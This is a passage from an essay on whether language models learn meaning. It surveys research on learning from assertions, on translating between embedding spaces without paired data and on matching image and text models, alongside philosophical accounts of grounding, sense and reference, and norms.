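Merrill and his colleagues proved that this is possible for any language, such as arithmetic, in which an expression has the same value wherever it can occur. To represent an expression, the learner goes through a fixed list of all strings, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value. It uses that string's position in the list as the representation. If we leave out strings that aren't proper expressions, the list starts 0, 1, 2, 3, 4.

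| Expression | First match in the list | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| 2+2 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 1+2 | 3 | 4 |

The learner now treats "2+2" and "4" alike and "1+2" differently. But it has learned only which expressions are equal, not what they refer to. If we swapped the numbers they refer to, as in Putnam's argument about the planets, every answer would stay the same, so the theorem is also about the roles of expressions.

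They also proved that assertions are not always enough when an expression's value depends on its context. Consider this program:

```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
```

Any other whole number can replace the 7. M is the same in every program, but the learner doesn't know what it is, and it may be infinite. The learner can ask whether "leq()" has the same value as "True", which is so if the number in the program is less than M. Suppose it asks about every number up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, in which case the two expressions always agree, or it could be 1,001, in which case they disagree from 1,001 onwards. Getting the same answer for more numbers wouldn't settle the question, because M could still be finite but larger than all of them.

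This is a real limit, but it would also apply to a person who could ask only the same questions. The proof also requires the learner to be right about every number, however large. If no program contained a number above a million, about twenty well-chosen questions would be enough. Merrill and his colleagues expected natural language to be harder still, partly because a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text, but they did not prove anything about it.

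*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes a test of the idea on models trained only on expressions in a simple logical language. The models could reliably evaluate and compare the expressions as long as each one had a fixed value. When the researchers removed that feature and kept everything else the same, performance fell substantially.

### Translating between two models without a dictionary

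Two separately trained models put the same sentence at unrelated points in their vector spaces. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a program could learn to translate between such spaces with no examples of matching vectors. They gave the program a million vectors from each of two models that turn a whole passage into one vector. The two sets came from different passages.

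The training had three main requirements. Translated vectors had to be hard to tell apart from the second model's own vectors. Translating a vector into the other space and back had to return it roughly to where it started. And vectors that were similar to each other had to stay similar after translation.

Both models encoded the same passages, and the researchers checked how often a translated vector was closer to the correct vector than to any other candidate. The table gives the results for translation into the space of a model called GTR. There were 8,192 candidates, or 800 for the tweets.

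| Source model | Questions and Wikipedia answers | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE | 91% | 95% | 12% |
| E5 | 82% | 80% | 1% |

For these pairs, untranslated vectors almost never matched on the first kind of text. A standard matching method also almost never succeeded, even though it could use the set of possible answers. For the GTE pair, accuracy fell to about zero when the researchers left out either the round trip or the rule about similar passages. Training was also unstable, so they chose the best of several attempts. The program may have done so much worse on medical records because it had trained only on the first kind of text.

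These results weaken Fodor and Lepore's objection that we can't compare two networks without first knowing which parts correspond. Here a program found the correspondence from the overall pattern, much as McCarthy's codebreaker would.

But the matching shows only that a passage has a similar role in two systems, not what the passage is about in either. Both models learned from human-written text, so their common structure might come from the world or from the habits of the people who write about it.

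### Matching words with pictures

In *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kennington (2026) describes asking students what "red" means. They always struggle to answer, although those who can see can easily pick out red things. If we learn such words through experience, a model that has only text seems to lack the experience it needs to learn what they mean.

Bender and Koller described a test of whether a model can learn meaning from form alone. Suppose a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing connecting the two. We then show it a photograph and ask how many of the dogs are jumping. They called the test ridiculous because they believed the form of English contains no information about which things outside language a speaker might be referring to.

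Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, found that in many cases they could match the vectors of image models and language models without any paired examples. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) likewise reports a rough match using only the shapes of the two vector spaces. The method relies on similar patterns in both spaces. If the vectors for photographs of dogs are close to those for photographs of wolves and far from those for photographs of pizzas, and the vectors for sentences about these things are arranged similarly, a program can try to rotate one space until it fits the other.

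In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) made matching image models with language models much more reliable. They used about 41,000 photographs and 41,000 captions, none of which belonged to any of the photographs. Matching one image model with one language model failed in 68 of 105 trials. They then combined several image models into one space and several language models into another, matched the two combined spaces, and had no failures.

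A trial counted as a failure if, on average, more than 5 percent of the captions in a separate test set ranked above a photograph's correct caption. With the combined spaces, the average was about 1 percent, or about 400 of 40,500 captions. In another test, with 1,000 photographs and 5,000 captions, the top-ranked caption was correct for 22 percent of the photographs. Guessing would score about 0.1 percent, and a similar method trained on correctly paired photographs and captions scored 36 percent.

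So text contains information about which things its words go with, and a program can use that information once it also has pictures. This is the first of these results to concern how words refer to things in the world, and it counts against Bender and Koller's claim that text lacks this information. However, ranking captions is much easier than counting the jumping dogs in a picture, and people had written these captions to describe photographs from the same collection.

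The method also failed completely on X-rays and other medical images, and on molecules. In both cases it scored wrong matches higher than the matches obtained from correct pairs, so the best-fitting interpretation was not the right one. It was wrong because of what the doctors and chemists had been writing about, and the fit between the two spaces did not depend on that.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for where a language model connects words to a described or pictured scene. They found that this happens mainly in the middle layers, where components called attention heads collect information about the scene and use it to predict the right word. They found the same mechanism in conversations that included images and in two kinds of network, but not in an older kind that reads text in one direction and keeps a running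 summary.

Information about a scene can affect a word's role in the system, but whether it also connects the word with the world depends on where the information comes from. If it comes from a camera pointed at a horse, the model's "horse" has a causal connection with the animal. With a written description, the connection runs through whoever wrote it.

### Does a model get around the grounding problem?

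Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models get around the grounding problem rather than solve it, by using text whose words people have already connected with the world. They set this out in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them. In their diagram, a person can get from a question to a claim about the world either by reading and interpreting reliable texts or by prompting a model and interpreting its output. An arrow for experience leads directly from the person to the world, and the model has no such arrow.

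They call an answer sound if it contains only claims that a well-informed person could have drawn from reliable texts. Suppose all such texts say that a bridge opened in 1932. Then "1932" is a sound answer and "1931" is a hallucination, even if the bridge actually opened in 1931.

The diagram is useful for locating errors, but it assumes rather than shows that the model's words mean nothing until someone reads them. Its arrow from the output to a claim about the world stands for the user's interpretation. Someone who thinks words keep their reference as they pass from speaker to speaker would draw this arrow differently, while agreeing that the reference originally came from people.

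### Sense without reference

Schüle thinks the answer to the octopus argument depends on which kind of meaning we have in mind. Frege distinguished an expression's reference from its sense, the way it presents what it refers to. In the stroke system, "|| + |" and "|||" have the same reference but different senses.

According to Schüle, a model trained only on text has no direct reference to the world, but its vectors have much in common with Frege's senses. Like a sense, a vector can belong to a word that refers to nothing, is not private to one person, and stays the same in the same context. The vectors of the words also help determine the vector of the sentence, as senses do. Bertrand Russell's theory is less favourable to models, because he held that some words get their meaning from direct acquaintance with what we perceive, and a model that receives only text perceives nothing.

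The comparison with Frege is weak in one respect, because a vector on its own doesn't seem to determine a reference. Schüle mentions Michael Dummett's view that a sense is a means of doing so. The experiments with photographs give the comparison some support by showing that a text model's vectors can help to pick out the right picture. But the vectors can also pick out the wrong one, which a means of determining reference should not do.

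Others explain meaning without reference. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) cites Jaroslav Peregrin, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, and Vladimír Havlík as philosophers and scientists who explain meaning through a word's role in inference, or who take a related view. In a 2022 paper, Piantadosi and Hill argue that language models probably capture important aspects of meaning because of how their internal states are related. They add that we have to examine those states to settle the question, because a model's design, training text and goal of predicting words can't settle it.

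The experiments with Othello and with translated vectors are the kind of examination they ask for, and the results support their view about roles. But the results don't remove the difficulty with a word like "water", whose role doesn't determine which liquid it refers to. A defender can answer that role is an important part of meaning even if it isn't all of it, but this is a weaker claim than saying that operations determine what symbols refer to.

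### Is the meaning in the exchange with users?

Bender and Koller said that when A accepted "Cool idea, great job!" as praise for her catapult, she alone had given it meaning. Several recent writers focus on the reader's part in the exchange. Gvoždiak argues that people who talk to a language model have to help create the context in which its words make sense, both for the model and for themselves. He also describes Reto Gubelmann's view that the grounding problem doesn't apply to language models, because words get their meaning from a community's norms for using them. On this view, the norms leave traces in the training text, and a model can in principle learn them.

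Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, agrees that norms matter but attributes them entirely to people. People decide whether an answer is correct and are accountable for it, and what the answer counts as depends on how they take it up. On this view, to assert something is to have a place in a practice where others can challenge you and you bear the consequences of being wrong. Greater capability doesn't give a model such a place, so no probe of its vectors or test of its behaviour could show that it has one.

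This account explains well why we blame a company or a careless user, not the program, when someone acts on a false answer, but it explains less convincingly what words refer to. Luke's text message about Peano was false because of how other people had used the name, and it would have been false even if nobody had ever held him to it. Fenoglio could reply that Luke belongs to a community that *could* have held him to it. Fenoglio would then need to explain what it takes to belong, and leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system a place in such a community.
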